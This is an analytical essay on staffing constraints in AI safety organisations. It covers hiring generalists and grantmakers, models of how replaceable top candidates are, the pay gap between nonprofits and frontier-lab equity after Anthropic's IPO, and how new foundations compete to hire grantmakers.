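Coefficient Giving now seems to want both generalists and people with policy experience. It wrote in its 2026 notice that its governance team was open to talented generalists but particularly interested in people who had worked in government, at a think tank or on policy at a frontier lab. When it hired Caleb Watney to lead its policy work, it quoted a colleague saying that very few people had such extensive experience of national policymaking. An experienced leader can correct beginners' mistakes, so a funder may need only a few people like Watney, but each of them will be very hard to replace.

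### Generalists and senior operations staff

Safety organisations can usually hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field. Programme managers and recruiters are harder to find because they need to know who does what in AI safety and which skills the field lacks. Heads of operations and chiefs of staff are the hardest to find. According to Zurek, employers want people who are both experienced and committed to the mission, but mostly find committed junior candidates and experienced ones who care less about the mission.

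An unfilled operations post can stop an organisation from growing, because someone has to organise recruitment, manage contracts and make sure people get paid. If a good head of operations would let an organisation hire three more researchers, failing to fill the post means it also loses those researchers' work.

Research fellowships don't help much in filling non-research roles, since most select people for their research skills. Organisers of university AI safety groups have more relevant experience, because they already run events and recruit members, but most study technical subjects and hope to become researchers, partly because research usually pays better.

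Many generalist jobs attract hundreds of applicants, but employers consider almost none of them suitable. Zurek suggested that hardly anyone outside AI safety and effective altruism had experience of building a field, for example by recruiting people and starting programmes for them. Commenters were astonished and pointed to the environmental, labour and health movements, which have employed organisers for decades. Zurek replied that such people exist but are hard to find, partly because few have "fieldbuilder" in their job title. The shortage is therefore partly due to employers not looking in the right places.

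Employers may also fail to recognise good outsiders when they apply. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people who lead organisations or help them hire. Three organisations had trouble judging experience from elsewhere. Five people on the hiring side described questions about values that mostly tested whether candidates had attended the right events and knew the field's vocabulary. One person with about 15 years' experience in digital products found that safety organisations couldn't see how to use it.

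Some people with impressive CVs do badly in work trials. At one organisation where this happened, a candidate whose background seemed less relevant did very well.

One interviewee recommended copying parts of the Presidential Management Fellowship, a former US government programme. Graduates in any subject took the same national test of writing, analysis and communication. Every federal agency recognised the result, and those who passed got two years of paid work, during which they could find out whether the job suited them. A shared test could help safety organisations compare outsiders without relying on personal contacts, but the organisations would first have to agree on what to test, and they have not yet done so.

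### How good the runner-up is

Even if several candidates could do a job, the best one may be much better than the rest. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds* (2019) explored this with a simple spreadsheet model that drew imaginary applicants at random.

In one version, ability followed a normal distribution, as height roughly does. Most people were close to average and nobody was ten times better than anyone else. As more people applied, the gap between the best two shrank to about 0.3 standard deviations, so losing the first choice was only a modest setback. (The standard deviation measures how widely people are spread around the average.)

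In another version, ability followed a log-normal distribution, which looks more like income or academic citations, with a few people far ahead of everyone else. The gap between the best two applicants grew as more people applied, because the greater chance of finding someone exceptional outweighed the extra competition. A hiring round with more applicants can therefore produce a first choice who is harder to replace.

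The size of the gap between the best candidate and the runner-up still matters. Suppose each standard deviation on the underlying normal scale multiplies a person's output by about 2.7. If the best candidate leads by 0.3 standard deviations, they produce 35% more than the runner-up, who produces about three quarters as much as they do. Hiring the runner-up instead would be a loss to the employer, but much better than leaving the post empty.

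The model also shows why the number of hires matters. In the log-normal version, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants was only a twentieth of the gap between the best two. A funder that hires ten people for similar jobs should expect the eleventh to be nearly as good as the tenth. Rejecting the eleventh is more likely to reflect where the funder set its hiring bar than a sudden drop in ability. Specialist posts are different because only a few applicants may be able to do the work.

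80,000 Hours was unsure which version was more realistic. Some evidence suggests that output is normally distributed even in complex jobs such as medicine, though 80,000 Hours suspected that differences are larger in research. It also found that errors in assessing candidates reduced the gap, because the person who looks best may not be the best.

Some employers say they have no acceptable second choice. When Coefficient offered Mendel a job, it told him he was the only candidate left. Mendel thinks the main reason is that few suitable people apply. Coefficient wanted grantmakers who could succeed as researchers, and most such people prefer to stay in research. Those who know the field well usually have jobs they like.

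One of Mendel's colleagues wrote that without Mendel, Coefficient would have made fewer and worse grants in interpretability and theory, because nobody else on the team knew those areas as well. But another commenter had contacted about ten people he thought would make good grantmakers, and many were interested in choosing grants alongside their research or other jobs, though they didn't want to leave those jobs entirely. An employer with no runner-up for a full-time post may therefore have several candidates for a part-time one.

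Suppose a nonprofit wants Nadia to lead a research team. The team would finish ten useful studies a year under Nadia, nine under a close runner-up, four under a weak runner-up, and none without a leader. Nadia now leads a university team that would finish five fewer studies a year if she left, because the university has nobody to take over.

The runner-up's other options count as well. If Nadia gets the job, the close runner-up goes to another organisation and adds six studies a year there, while the weak one adds two. The overall effect of hiring Nadia is:

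gain at the nonprofit − loss at the university + what the runner-up adds elsewhere

| Runner-up | Gain at the nonprofit | After the loss at the university | After adding the runner-up's other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close (nine studies) | 1 | −4 | +2 |
| Weak (four studies) | 6 | +1 | +3 |
| None | 10 | +5 | +5 |

The nonprofit gains only one study if the runner-up is close, and the field would be worse off if the runner-up found nothing else to do. With no runner-up, the nonprofit gains ten studies, but the field gains only five. If the university could find a successor to do three of the five studies it would otherwise lose, every figure in the last two columns would rise by three.

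When an employer replaces someone with a person who already has a job, it creates a vacancy elsewhere, which may lead to another. Economists call this a vacancy chain. Murray uses the idea in *Reallocation and Retirements* to study what happens when workers retire.

In AI safety, it matters a great deal where the chain of replacements ends. If the university replaces Nadia with a manager from an ordinary software company, the field gains a worker and the company loses one. If the university can only hire from another safety organisation, the field still has a gap. *Replaceability with differing priorities*, a forum post, gives less weight to what people further along the chain do next, because they are less likely to care about the same problems.

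Senior researchers and managers tend to leave the biggest gaps when they change jobs, because their old employer then has to look for the same scarce skills the new one needed. Someone from outside the field may be less productive at first, but hiring them takes nobody away from existing safety work.

### How AI tools change the skills employers want

AI agents are changing how researchers and engineers work. In late 2025, some teams at frontier labs told MATS Research that their work had completely changed within three years. Teams were moving towards agents that could add whole features to a program on their own. Experienced engineers got much more out of these agents than juniors did, because they noticed badly designed code and told the agent how to fix it. Juniors often accepted poor code that someone later had to rewrite.

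AI tools can change who is hard to replace. Suppose that without them, Omar runs eight experiments a year and a quarter produce something useful. Lena runs only four, but she chooses them better and half are useful. Each produces two useful results a year, so either could replace the other. If AI tools allow each of them to run 40 experiments a year, Omar produces ten useful results and Lena produces 20. Lena is then harder to replace, because Omar can no longer make up for weaker judgment by running more experiments than she does.

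The employers MATS interviewed also expected to need fewer juniors for technical work over the next two to five years, and more people who could choose problems, make strategic decisions, deal with other people and direct AI systems. 80,000 Hours reported in January 2026 that the field would increasingly depend on experienced managers to check what AI produces, train colleagues to use the tools and coordinate teams of people and AIs. By May, Zurek thought AI was moving demand towards senior people and would probably keep reducing the need for juniors.

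Demand for specialist skills is harder to predict. Zurek cites a recent analysis of 80,000 Hours' job board, which found that nearly half the jobs at AI labs required knowledge of information security. Few programmes train people for this work in AI safety. But Anthropic's model Mythos, which is very good at finding security flaws, could change what employers need. Zurek wants someone to forecast the effect before the field invests heavily in training.

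The expected advantage of senior people also depends on what AI still does badly. In the example, if AI could choose experiments as well as Lena, Omar could use it to match her results. Employers would then have less reason to compete for people with good research taste. They would still need people they trusted to decide what the research was for and whether to act on the results. A reference from someone who had worked with the candidate might then matter even more.

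## How far pay decides where people work

AI-safety nonprofits have raised their salaries substantially, and METR now advertises salaries about as high as OpenAI's for similar work. But frontier labs also give their staff shares, which at Anthropic have been worth far more than any salary.

### Advertised salaries

The table gives pay from notices published in 2026. Coefficient Giving's figures for grantmakers come from its spring hiring round, and those for researchers come from its June notice, *Research Fellow / Research Officer / Senior Researcher / Research Director (GCR)*. METR's general research post comes from a job list (METR, 2026), and its higher-paid one comes from a late-August notice, *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*. The figures for the two labs come from IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*.

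| Employer | Post | Advertised pay |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Senior Program Associate (grantmaker) | $151,800–$189,000 |
| Coefficient Giving | Associate Program Officer | $204,500–$254,000 |
| Coefficient Giving | Program Officer | $225,000–$280,000 |
| Coefficient Giving | Senior Program Officer | $257,000–$319,500 |
| Coefficient Giving | Senior researcher or research director | $319,500–$416,000 |
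| METR | Member of Technical Staff (research and engineering) | $285,548–$503,116 |
| METR | Investigator of AI security incidents | $402,048–$578,583 |
| OpenAI | Safety researcher on the Preparedness team, which studies severe risks | $295,000–$445,000 |
| Anthropic | Safety fellow | $3,850 a week, or about $200,000 over a full year |

The ranges are not quite comparable because Coefficient Giving's figures for grantmakers include a retirement contribution of 15%, up to $24,500, while METR's cover base salary alone. Excluding that contribution, Coefficient Giving's lowest-paid US grantmaker would get about $129,000 in cash. METR also matches retirement savings up to 8% of salary, according to its *Careers* page, which describes its base salaries as competitive with those at top AI labs. The OpenAI post supports that claim, but one post is weak evidence about pay across a whole company.

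Government institutes, universities and nonprofits have no shares to offer.

### What lab shares have been worth

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. At that price, the company's staff held about $232 billion in equity, an average of about $44 million for each of its 5,300 employees, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026). The shares closed the first day at $97.17, which raised the total to over $270 billion, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026).

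Few employees have holdings close to the average. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimates that about 600 people have more than $100 million each and that 96% of the staff have more than $1 million. Another firm, Sacra, more cautiously estimates that about 2,800 current and former employees could have at least $1 million in vested equity, which they have already earned the right to keep. Both estimates come from models because Anthropic's filing does not list each employee's holdings, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*.

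How much an employee gains from stock options depends heavily on when they joined. An option lets an employee buy a share later at a price set when the company grants the option. That price averaged 52 cents for the options Anthropic granted through 2023. An employee with 100,000 of them had gained about $8.2 million when the shares reached $83.

A researcher who joins Anthropic now gets shares at today's price. For those shares to grow 160-fold, as the early ones did, the company would have to be worth about $240 trillion, roughly twice the world's annual economic output. New recruits may still do very well, but a nonprofit doesn't have to compete with the fortunes of people hired in 2023.

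Anthropic's current spending is a better guide. In *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, Hale (2026) put the company's staff costs at more than $100,000 per person per month, or over $1.2 million a year. That is an average across all jobs, and share awards probably account for much of it, since advertised salaries are far lower. METR's top salary for its general research post is less than half that average.

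People who already work at a lab also have to consider what they would lose by leaving. At the end of September, holders of Anthropic options had paper gains of $119 billion, of which $73 billion had vested. The other $46 billion averages about $8.7 million per employee, and people who quit normally forfeit unvested options. Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, said very few staff had left and they understood what they would give up, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*.

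Vested shares may have the opposite effect, because someone who can sell a few million dollars' worth no longer needs a lab salary and may find it easier to join a nonprofit. Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. If money has been keeping safety researchers at Anthropic, more of them may leave over the next year or two.

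### METR's difficulty in hiring

Beth Barnes of METR told Business Insider that the organization was short of people, not money. Neev Parikh, a researcher there, said the shortage already limited which questions METR could study, especially about how AI systems reason internally. He wanted the whole field to be ten times larger, according to 金融界.

METR's later fundraising supports Barnes's claim about money. It secured commitments of about $71 million over six months, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

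METR has also raised its pay. In 2024 it offered research engineers $180,000 to $420,000. By December 2025 the range for people leading a line of research was $250,000 to $450,000, according to METR's *Research Stream Lead*. The maximum for its general research post then rose to the $503,000 that Business Insider reported. At about the same time, METR's *Platform Engineer, Application Security* listed pay of up to $579,000, and METR was willing to go "much higher" than its stated range for exceptional researchers.

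A nonprofit can offer half a million dollars a year and still have too few staff, and it isn't clear why. Candidates may be comparing total pay and choosing the labs. METR's president, Chris Painter, said that its salaries were close to those at AI companies but that it had no shares to offer. It might also be that very few people can do the work, however much it pays.

METR's requirements may also rule people out. It strongly prefers technical staff to spend three to five days a week in its Berkeley office, and its selection process can include several tests and a two-day in-person trial. A good engineer with a family in London might not apply even for $600,000.

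The number of offers METR makes would help to distinguish between these explanations. If lab pay is the main obstacle, METR should be making many offers that candidates turn down. If the skills are rare or METR's requirements are strict, it should be making few offers. The pay rises alone can't show which explanation is right, because Anthropic's shares were gaining value rapidly over the same period.

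Painter thought more company employees might join if governments set up clear regulation. US lawmakers were considering a bill that would require outside security audits of large AI developers, and METR might carry out such audits. Some researchers may be more willing to give up shares for a job in which companies have to act on their findings.

### What it costs to match an offer

Suppose a nonprofit with 35 staff wants a researcher who will come only for $400,000, which is $100,000 more than it pays people in similar jobs. It could pay the newcomer more than everyone else, but colleagues who do the same work would soon ask for the same. If it raises everyone's pay by $100,000, the first-year cost of the hire is:

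$400,000 + (35 × $100,000) = $3.9 million

The nonprofit pays almost ten times the new researcher's salary to hire that one person, and it keeps paying the higher rate in later years. The cost per hire falls quickly if the higher rate attracts more people.

| People hired at $400,000 | Total first-year cost | Cost per hire |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.9 million | $3.9 million |
| 5 | $5.5 million | $1.1 million |
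| 10 | $7.5 million | $750,000 |
| 20 | $11.5 million | $575,000 |

This can explain why an employer with money still has vacancies. The nonprofit would hire ten more people at its present salaries, but it may not want to spend $3.9 million to hire one. Higher pay might fill some of its vacancies, even though they look to outsiders like a shortage of people.

METR has about 35 staff and could probably afford an extra $3.9 million. Matching a lab's total pay would be much harder. If METR paid everyone $500,000 and raised that to $1.2 million to attract one more researcher, the raises and the new salary would together cost $25.7 million in the first year, more than a third of its recent commitments.

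Whether a hire is worth $3.9 million depends on the job. Coefficient Giving reports that its grantmakers working on catastrophic risks are responsible for more than $10 million a year each on average, and that many direct over $50 million in their first year. Under the earlier assumptions for a candidate below the hiring bar, a grantmaker adds value equal to 15% of the money they direct, so one who directs $50 million adds $7.5 million. A funder with 35 staff would need someone who could direct at least $26 million a year to justify the $3.9 million cost of matching.

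The extra pay can also help the employer keep staff. If it prevents two resignations that would each have cost $1 million in lost work and recruitment, the net cost of the hire falls to $1.9 million. Employers can avoid some of the expense by paying more only for particular jobs, as METR does for people who investigate security incidents. This works best when the jobs are clearly different, because researchers who run similar experiments will probably expect similar pay.

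Anthropic has far more money than any nonprofit but has still refused to match individual offers. When Meta tried to hire its researchers in 2025, CEO Dario Amodei would not raise salaries to keep them, Burleigh (2025) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million*. Amodei told staff that special deals for a few people would be unfair to everyone else and damage the company's culture, according to Eastern Eye's *Why Dario Amodei went from leaving OpenAI over principles*.

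### Whether nonprofits should pay more

Higher pay helps most in recruiting people who have families or established careers. A 24-year-old who shares a flat can manage on much less than a 45-year-old with two children. In October 2026 a typical home in San Francisco sold for $1.7 million, nearly 19% more than a year earlier. That price is 11 times the lowest salary Coefficient offered grantmakers and more than three times the top of METR's general research range. AI safety is short of experienced managers, so salaries that suit only young people keep out many of the people it needs most.

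How far a salary goes depends on where the employee lives. Coefficient hires grantmakers in many countries and lets most of them work remotely, so a salary that looks modest in San Francisco may be generous elsewhere. METR prefers people in Berkeley, so its salaries have to cover housing in one of the world's most expensive markets.

Better pay also helps organisations keep staff. An employee who leaves takes years of knowledge with them, and the replacement may need months of a manager's time. Small organisations suffer most, since one resignation can end a line of research.

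Donors may object to high salaries. Someone who earns $80,000 and gives away a tenth of it might not want to fund a $500,000 salary, even if the researcher could earn twice as much at a lab. This matters less for organisations that get most of their money from a few very rich donors, who are used to paying market rates. But a nonprofit that wants many small donors, perhaps to become less dependent on Good Ventures, may have to choose between their support and hiring the candidates who could earn the most elsewhere.

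Accepting low pay can also show that an applicant cares about the work, because anyone who mainly wants money will go elsewhere. Commitment matters in jobs that are hard to supervise, such as deciding which grants to recommend. But willingness to accept low pay is a crude test of commitment because it also depends on an applicant's finances. A low salary may rule out a committed applicant with a mortgage and elderly parents but not a rich one with little interest in AI safety.

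Nonprofits may also bid against one another for the same people. If five organisations with 35 staff each raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to attract one another's researchers, they spend an extra $17.5 million a year without adding anyone to the field. The money is better spent if it attracts people from ordinary software companies, or persuades lab employees to move to a nonprofit where their work would do more good.

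In 2015, 80,000 Hours doubted that higher salaries would help much, partly because the skills took years to learn. That is still a good argument for jobs that need long experience of alignment research, but it is much weaker for managers and security engineers, many of whom already have most of the skills and work in other industries. A nonprofit that can afford to raise only some salaries should probably start with the jobs that people from other industries can do.

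### Recruits who come for the money

Anthropic's experience suggests that high pay can make it harder to judge whether employees are committed to the mission. In early August 2026, Axios quoted an unnamed source who said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was worried that new employees were joining for the money and not the mission. Critics online replied that Anthropic paid the most, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries*.

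Anthropic reportedly uses its interviews to find out what motivates applicants. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, described a question that asks applicants to weigh the company's mission against its share price. One applicant recalled a scenario in which safety concerns made the shares crash. Another wrote on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, that they had admitted they would be unhappy if the shares became worthless, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. Two former employees disputed that the interviews included such a question, according to Mint's *Mission vs profit at Anthropic*.

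Even if Anthropic does ask it, the answers may reveal little. Some candidates pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching, and those who most want the money have the strongest reason to rehearse. A job history is harder to fake. Someone who spent three years at a nonprofit on half the salary has shown that they will give up income for the work, unless they had no better offer.

The failed Meta offers are often taken as evidence of loyalty, but they can't show whether Anthropic's employees stayed more for the mission or for the money. Burleigh reported that Anthropic kept its staff better than Meta, OpenAI or Google DeepMind did. But the people who refused Meta's offers already owned Anthropic shares, which then rose so much that at least 400 early employees may now have $100 million or more. Those who refused may have believed in the mission and also expected to get rich.

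Coxon's resignation is better evidence, since he clearly lost money by leaving two months before his equity vested. It shows that pay isn't the deciding factor for everyone. But people who stay for their shares rarely announce it, so public resignations make pay look less important than it is.

### Credit, status and computing power

Pay also has to make up for what a job lacks. Grantmakers, for example, mostly don't get the public credit that researchers get for their papers, so a researcher who moves into grantmaking for two years may worry about being able to move back.

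Research has higher status than management or grantmaking, so employers could offer managers and grantmakers extra pay or more public credit to compensate. Coefficient instead advertised higher pay for senior research posts. Its June range for those posts started at $319,500, the top of its range for grantmakers. The research posts may be more senior, but the difference in pay gives a good researcher one more reason not to become a grantmaker.

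Computing power can matter more to a researcher than another $100,000 in salary. Suppose Ana can earn $600,000 at a lab, where she would have to wait weeks to run each experiment, or $450,000 at a nonprofit with $2 million for her team's computing. If she cares mainly about the results of her research, she may choose the nonprofit. An employer can also increase one team's computing budget without having to raise everyone else's salary to match.

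Nonprofits can sometimes get this computing power from the labs. METR, for example, accepts it from frontier AI companies but refuses their money. It has also begun sending researchers into labs for up to several weeks at a time to investigate incidents and test how well the companies monitor their AI agents. This gives its staff some of the access that would otherwise require joining a lab, and they keep their independence.

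### Earning shares to give away

Some people who could work at a nonprofit join a lab partly so that they can donate more. Anthropic encourages this by matching its employees' donations. Those who joined before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half their vested shares, and the company gives three dollars for every dollar pledged. Later recruits can pledge up to a quarter, which the company matches one for one, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026).

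An early employee who pledges half of $10 million in vested shares would therefore direct $20 million to charity, including the company's contribution. A recent recruit with $1 million in vested shares could direct $500,000, about enough to pay one METR researcher for a year.

Even so, the recruit might do more good by working at METR. If METR has the money but can't find another researcher, a donation won't fill the post. METR also refuses donations from frontier labs and their employees. The same $500,000 could be worth more to a small nonprofit that has found a good candidate but can't afford to hire them.

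## Whether new foundations add grantmakers or hire one another's

Many of the Anthropic employees who plan to give away shares will want advice on where the money should go, and several foundations are recruiting people who can provide it. This hiring adds grantmakers to AI safety when the recruits come from outside philanthropy, but a recruit from another foundation may leave a post there that nobody else can fill.

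### The funders now recruiting

Most of the figures below come from the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest of public information and best guesses. The figures for the three largest funders come from a version of the bulletin on the website of Manifund (2026), an online grants platform.

| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff working on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
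| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | 18 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | 2 |

The staff numbers appear to include people who don't choose grants, since Coefficient's figure alone is higher than Hazell's estimate of all AI safety grantmakers worldwide. The 2026 forecasts are rough. The bulletin first put Longview at $350 million by assuming it would direct as much in the second half of the year as in the first. The $100 million for Macroscopic is probably too high for AI safety alone, since it is an upper limit that also covers investments and animal welfare, according to Macroscopic's job notice *Operations Manager, Finance and Compliance*.

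These funders support different work. Longview, which runs private funds for wealthy donors, has backed US policy advocacy, research on whether AI systems could be sentient, and safeguards built into computer chips. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, focuses on AI misuse, AI welfare, and cooperation between AI systems. It also invested early in Anthropic, according to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* page.

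Astralis Foundation gives about $25 million a year and pools money from several donors. It advertised for an *AI Governance Fund Lead* to raise money as well as spend it, and said in the advert that it could fund work that others can't. Governments make grants too. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, runs large programmes for outside researchers.

Apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders have worked in AI safety for years. The *AI safety funder bulletin* found little sign so far of large sums from donors newly worried about AI.

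### The OpenAI Foundation

*Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (Observer, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, gave only about $7.6 million in 2024, including $1 million to an AI safety fund and $950,000 to Berkeley for alignment research. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation received 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It promised $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", its name for helping society cope with more capable AI.

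On 24 March 2026 the foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, the economic effects of AI, AI resilience and community programmes. He did not say how much each would get.

Jacob Trefethen left Coefficient Giving to lead the foundation's life sciences programme. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the foundation had "hired away" his colleague. Trefethen had overseen more than $500 million in science and health grants at Coefficient, including work on a strep A vaccine. He moved from one health job to another, so AI safety didn't lose a grantmaker.

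Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, took charge of AI resilience. He says in *Resilience in the age of AI* that by June his team was completing more than $130 million in grants. The grants cover pandemics, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, as well as the safety of AI models. The bulletin's forecast of $250 million for AI safety is a guess based on this figure and the $1 billion plan, and it may include a good deal of work in those other areas.

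Of the senior recruits Taylor named in March, only Trefethen came from another large foundation. The others had worked at OpenAI or in business.

In August the OpenAI Foundation (2026) announced that it was hiring for more than 20 posts and described its team as "still small". The posts included heads of Alzheimer's research, grant operations and recruitment, so most of this hiring probably didn't compete with AI safety funders. The post of *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* clearly did. In the job notice, the foundation asks for at least three years' experience in AI safety and offers a base salary of $220,000 to $300,000. The job involves active grantmaking, and Coefficient wants people for the same work at similar pay.

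Coefficient can offer more independence from the labs. The OpenAI Foundation's grantmakers make recommendations to its board, and in June all but one of the foundation's directors also had a vote on OpenAI's board, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). A grantmaker who wanted to fund a critic of OpenAI would need approval from people who govern the company. The foundation says it operates independently, but some candidates and grantees may prefer a funder with no link to a lab.

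In September the foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. Christiano once led alignment research at OpenAI and now advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he has worked on testing advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation says he will take no part in the government's work on OpenAI or in any of its model evaluations. Even a part-time appointment can therefore deprive a government institute of much of an expert's help. Berger told Smith that such institutes already struggle to keep their staff.

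### Where the new grantmakers came from

Julian Hazell's move from Coefficient to Astralis is the clearest public example of one AI safety funder hiring from another. Hazell joined Coefficient in August 2023 and investigated grants for legal research, training programmes, tests of AI capabilities and public communication, according to his Coefficient Giving staff profile, *Julian Hazell*. He is now head of AI strategy at Astralis. Coefficient lost someone who knew several parts of the field and could help Astralis, a much smaller funder, decide what to support.

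Grantmakers moving between foundations can't account for most of the recent growth. Longview went from four grantmakers to ten in about a year. Coefficient's technical safety team tripled its staff over a similar period, and its annual grants rose from $40 million to $157 million. The $40 million figure comes from Open Philanthropy's job notice *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety* (2025). If the two had only hired each other's staff, one would have shrunk as the other grew. Some of the new grantmakers may have come from smaller funders, but those employ too few people to explain much of the increase.

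Only part of Longview Philanthropy's growth in grantmakers was in AI safety. Going into 2026, it had six grantmakers working on AI and four on nuclear weapons, and both teams had recently expanded, according to its *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*.

Hiring from outside philanthropy can also leave gaps. A foundation that hires a nonprofit's best research manager adds a grantmaker but may leave the nonprofit less able to use a grant. Mendel gave up research to become a grantmaker. Neither Longview nor Coefficient has published where its other recruits used to work.

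Longview Philanthropy has tried to recruit more widely. In *US AI Policy Grantmaker* (2026), it sought up to three people and listed experience in grantmaking, Congress, national security, law and AI companies as useful. It cared more about what candidates could do three to six months after joining than what they could already do. That makes it easier to hire someone from a congressional office who knows little about AI safety, as long as colleagues have time to teach them.

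Teaching newcomers takes up experienced staff's time. Zurek guesses that a team may not be able to grow much faster than Longview or Coefficient's technical team did without making worse grants. Neither funder has confirmed this, but a team that triples in a year has two new members for every existing one.

### When a move helps

Suppose Grace recommends $30 million in grants a year at an established foundation. A newer foundation has plenty of money but no grantmaker, so it hires her. She has to learn its procedures, so she recommends $10 million in her first six months and $15 million in the next six. Her old post is vacant for six months, and her successor then recommends $10 million by the end of the year.

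The two foundations together make $35 million in grants that year:

$10 million + $15 million + $10 million = $35 million

That is $5 million more than if Grace had stayed. In the second year, with both people working at full speed, the total is $60 million instead of $30 million. The result is very different if the successor would have become a grantmaker anyway.

| What happens when Grace moves | Grants in the first year if she stays | Grants if she moves | Change |
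|---|---|---|---|
| Someone new to grantmaking takes her old job after six months | $30 million | $35 million | +$5 million |
| Nobody takes her old job | $30 million | $25 million | −$5 million |
| A grantmaker from a third foundation takes it after six months, and that person's post stays empty | $60 million | $50 million | −$10 million |
| The newer foundation would otherwise have hired her successor at once | $55 million | $35 million | −$20 million |

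(The third row includes the $30 million that the third foundation's grantmaker would have recommended without the move.)

The second row may be the most realistic for Coefficient, which says it often has more posts than acceptable candidates. If it finds a good person after Grace leaves, it would probably have hired that person anyway, so it still has one fewer grantmaker than if she had stayed. About a year after Mendel accepted his job there, his team wanted to hire three or four more technical grantmakers, and he wrote in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* that it was far from obvious they would find enough.

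Grace's move can still be worthwhile. If nobody replaces her, the field makes $25 million in grants in the first year instead of $30 million, so each dollar has to do 20% more good at the newer foundation to make up the difference. After that she works at full speed, so any advantage the newer foundation has is a gain.

A new foundation might have an advantage if it can support projects that Coefficient can't. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, constraints on Coefficient's positioning prevent it from funding whole groups of projects. A grantmaker who moves to a funder without those constraints could help some of those projects start. A second large donor would also help the many organisations that don't want to depend on Good Ventures.

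The gain is much smaller if both foundations choose the same projects. Berger told Smith that Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation work in several of the same areas and compare notes. If Grace recommends the same evaluation group she would have recommended at her old job, a different donor pays for it and her old colleagues have more work.

### How much more money may come

The best-known forecast of new giving comes from Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*. It estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees will want to give $37 billion to $100 billion a year to all causes. The lower figure uses valuations from May 2026:

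| Source of money | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of a company worth $850 billion | About $220 billion |
| Anthropic's seven founders | They own 13% of a company worth $900 billion and give away 80% of it | About $90 billion |
| Anthropic's employees | Shares they have set aside for charity | About $60 billion |
| Total | | About $370 billion |

If the donors spend 10% a year, they give $37 billion. If both companies double in value and the donors spend 15%, they give about $111 billion, which Ransohoff rounds down to $100 billion. Total charitable giving in the United States is about $600 billion a year.

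Anthropic has since become more valuable. In September, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026) reported that the company could be valued at $2 trillion when it went public. The price in November implied a value of about $1.5 trillion. At that value, with Ransohoff's other assumptions unchanged, the total rises to about $475 billion and annual giving to about $48 billion.

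The assumption about spending is more doubtful. More than half of the original $370 billion belongs to the OpenAI Foundation. Spending 10% of its stake would take $22 billion a year, but it has planned for at least $1 billion, which is less than 0.5% of the stake. The foundation may give faster later, though OpenAI had not gone public by September and a stake in a private company is hard to sell. Ransohoff presents the forecast as what donors would like to spend if they could find enough good projects, and warns that the companies could stumble as FTX did.

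*Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026), an article from the philanthropy consultancy Geneva Global, compares the forecast with earlier excitement about the Giving Pledge and MacKenzie Scott's donations, and expresses doubt that the new money will be as transformative as people think.

If 5% of the forecast money went to AI safety, the field would receive between $1.9 billion and $5 billion a year, which could overwhelm its present grantmakers. The field would need 93 to 250 grantmakers if each handled $20 million a year, roughly the present average, or 37 to 100 if each handled $50 million. Foundations can't reach the higher numbers by hiring from one another, because only 30 to 60 people do the job now.

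### Giving money with fewer full-time grantmakers

Part-time evaluators can direct money without leaving their other jobs. Lightcone Commons, a fund that Oliver Habryka announced in 2026, uses the same process as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose temporary evaluators drew mixed reactions in the spring. Lightcone Commons aims to take less of applicants' and evaluators' time and to run four rounds a year. It expects to give about $20 million in 2026 with two staff. Its first donors include Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, so it gives existing donors another way to choose projects.

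Manifund lets selected people, called regrantors, decide which grants to make from a donor-funded budget. It made 234 grants in 2025 with one staff member working on AI safety, about as many as Coefficient published that year. But Manifund's grants totaled about $6 million, roughly $26,000 each, and the regrantors did much of the work. This approach suits someone who needs a few months' salary to test an idea, but it would be a poor way to decide on a grant as large as the one Coefficient recently recommended for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, which was more than $70 million.

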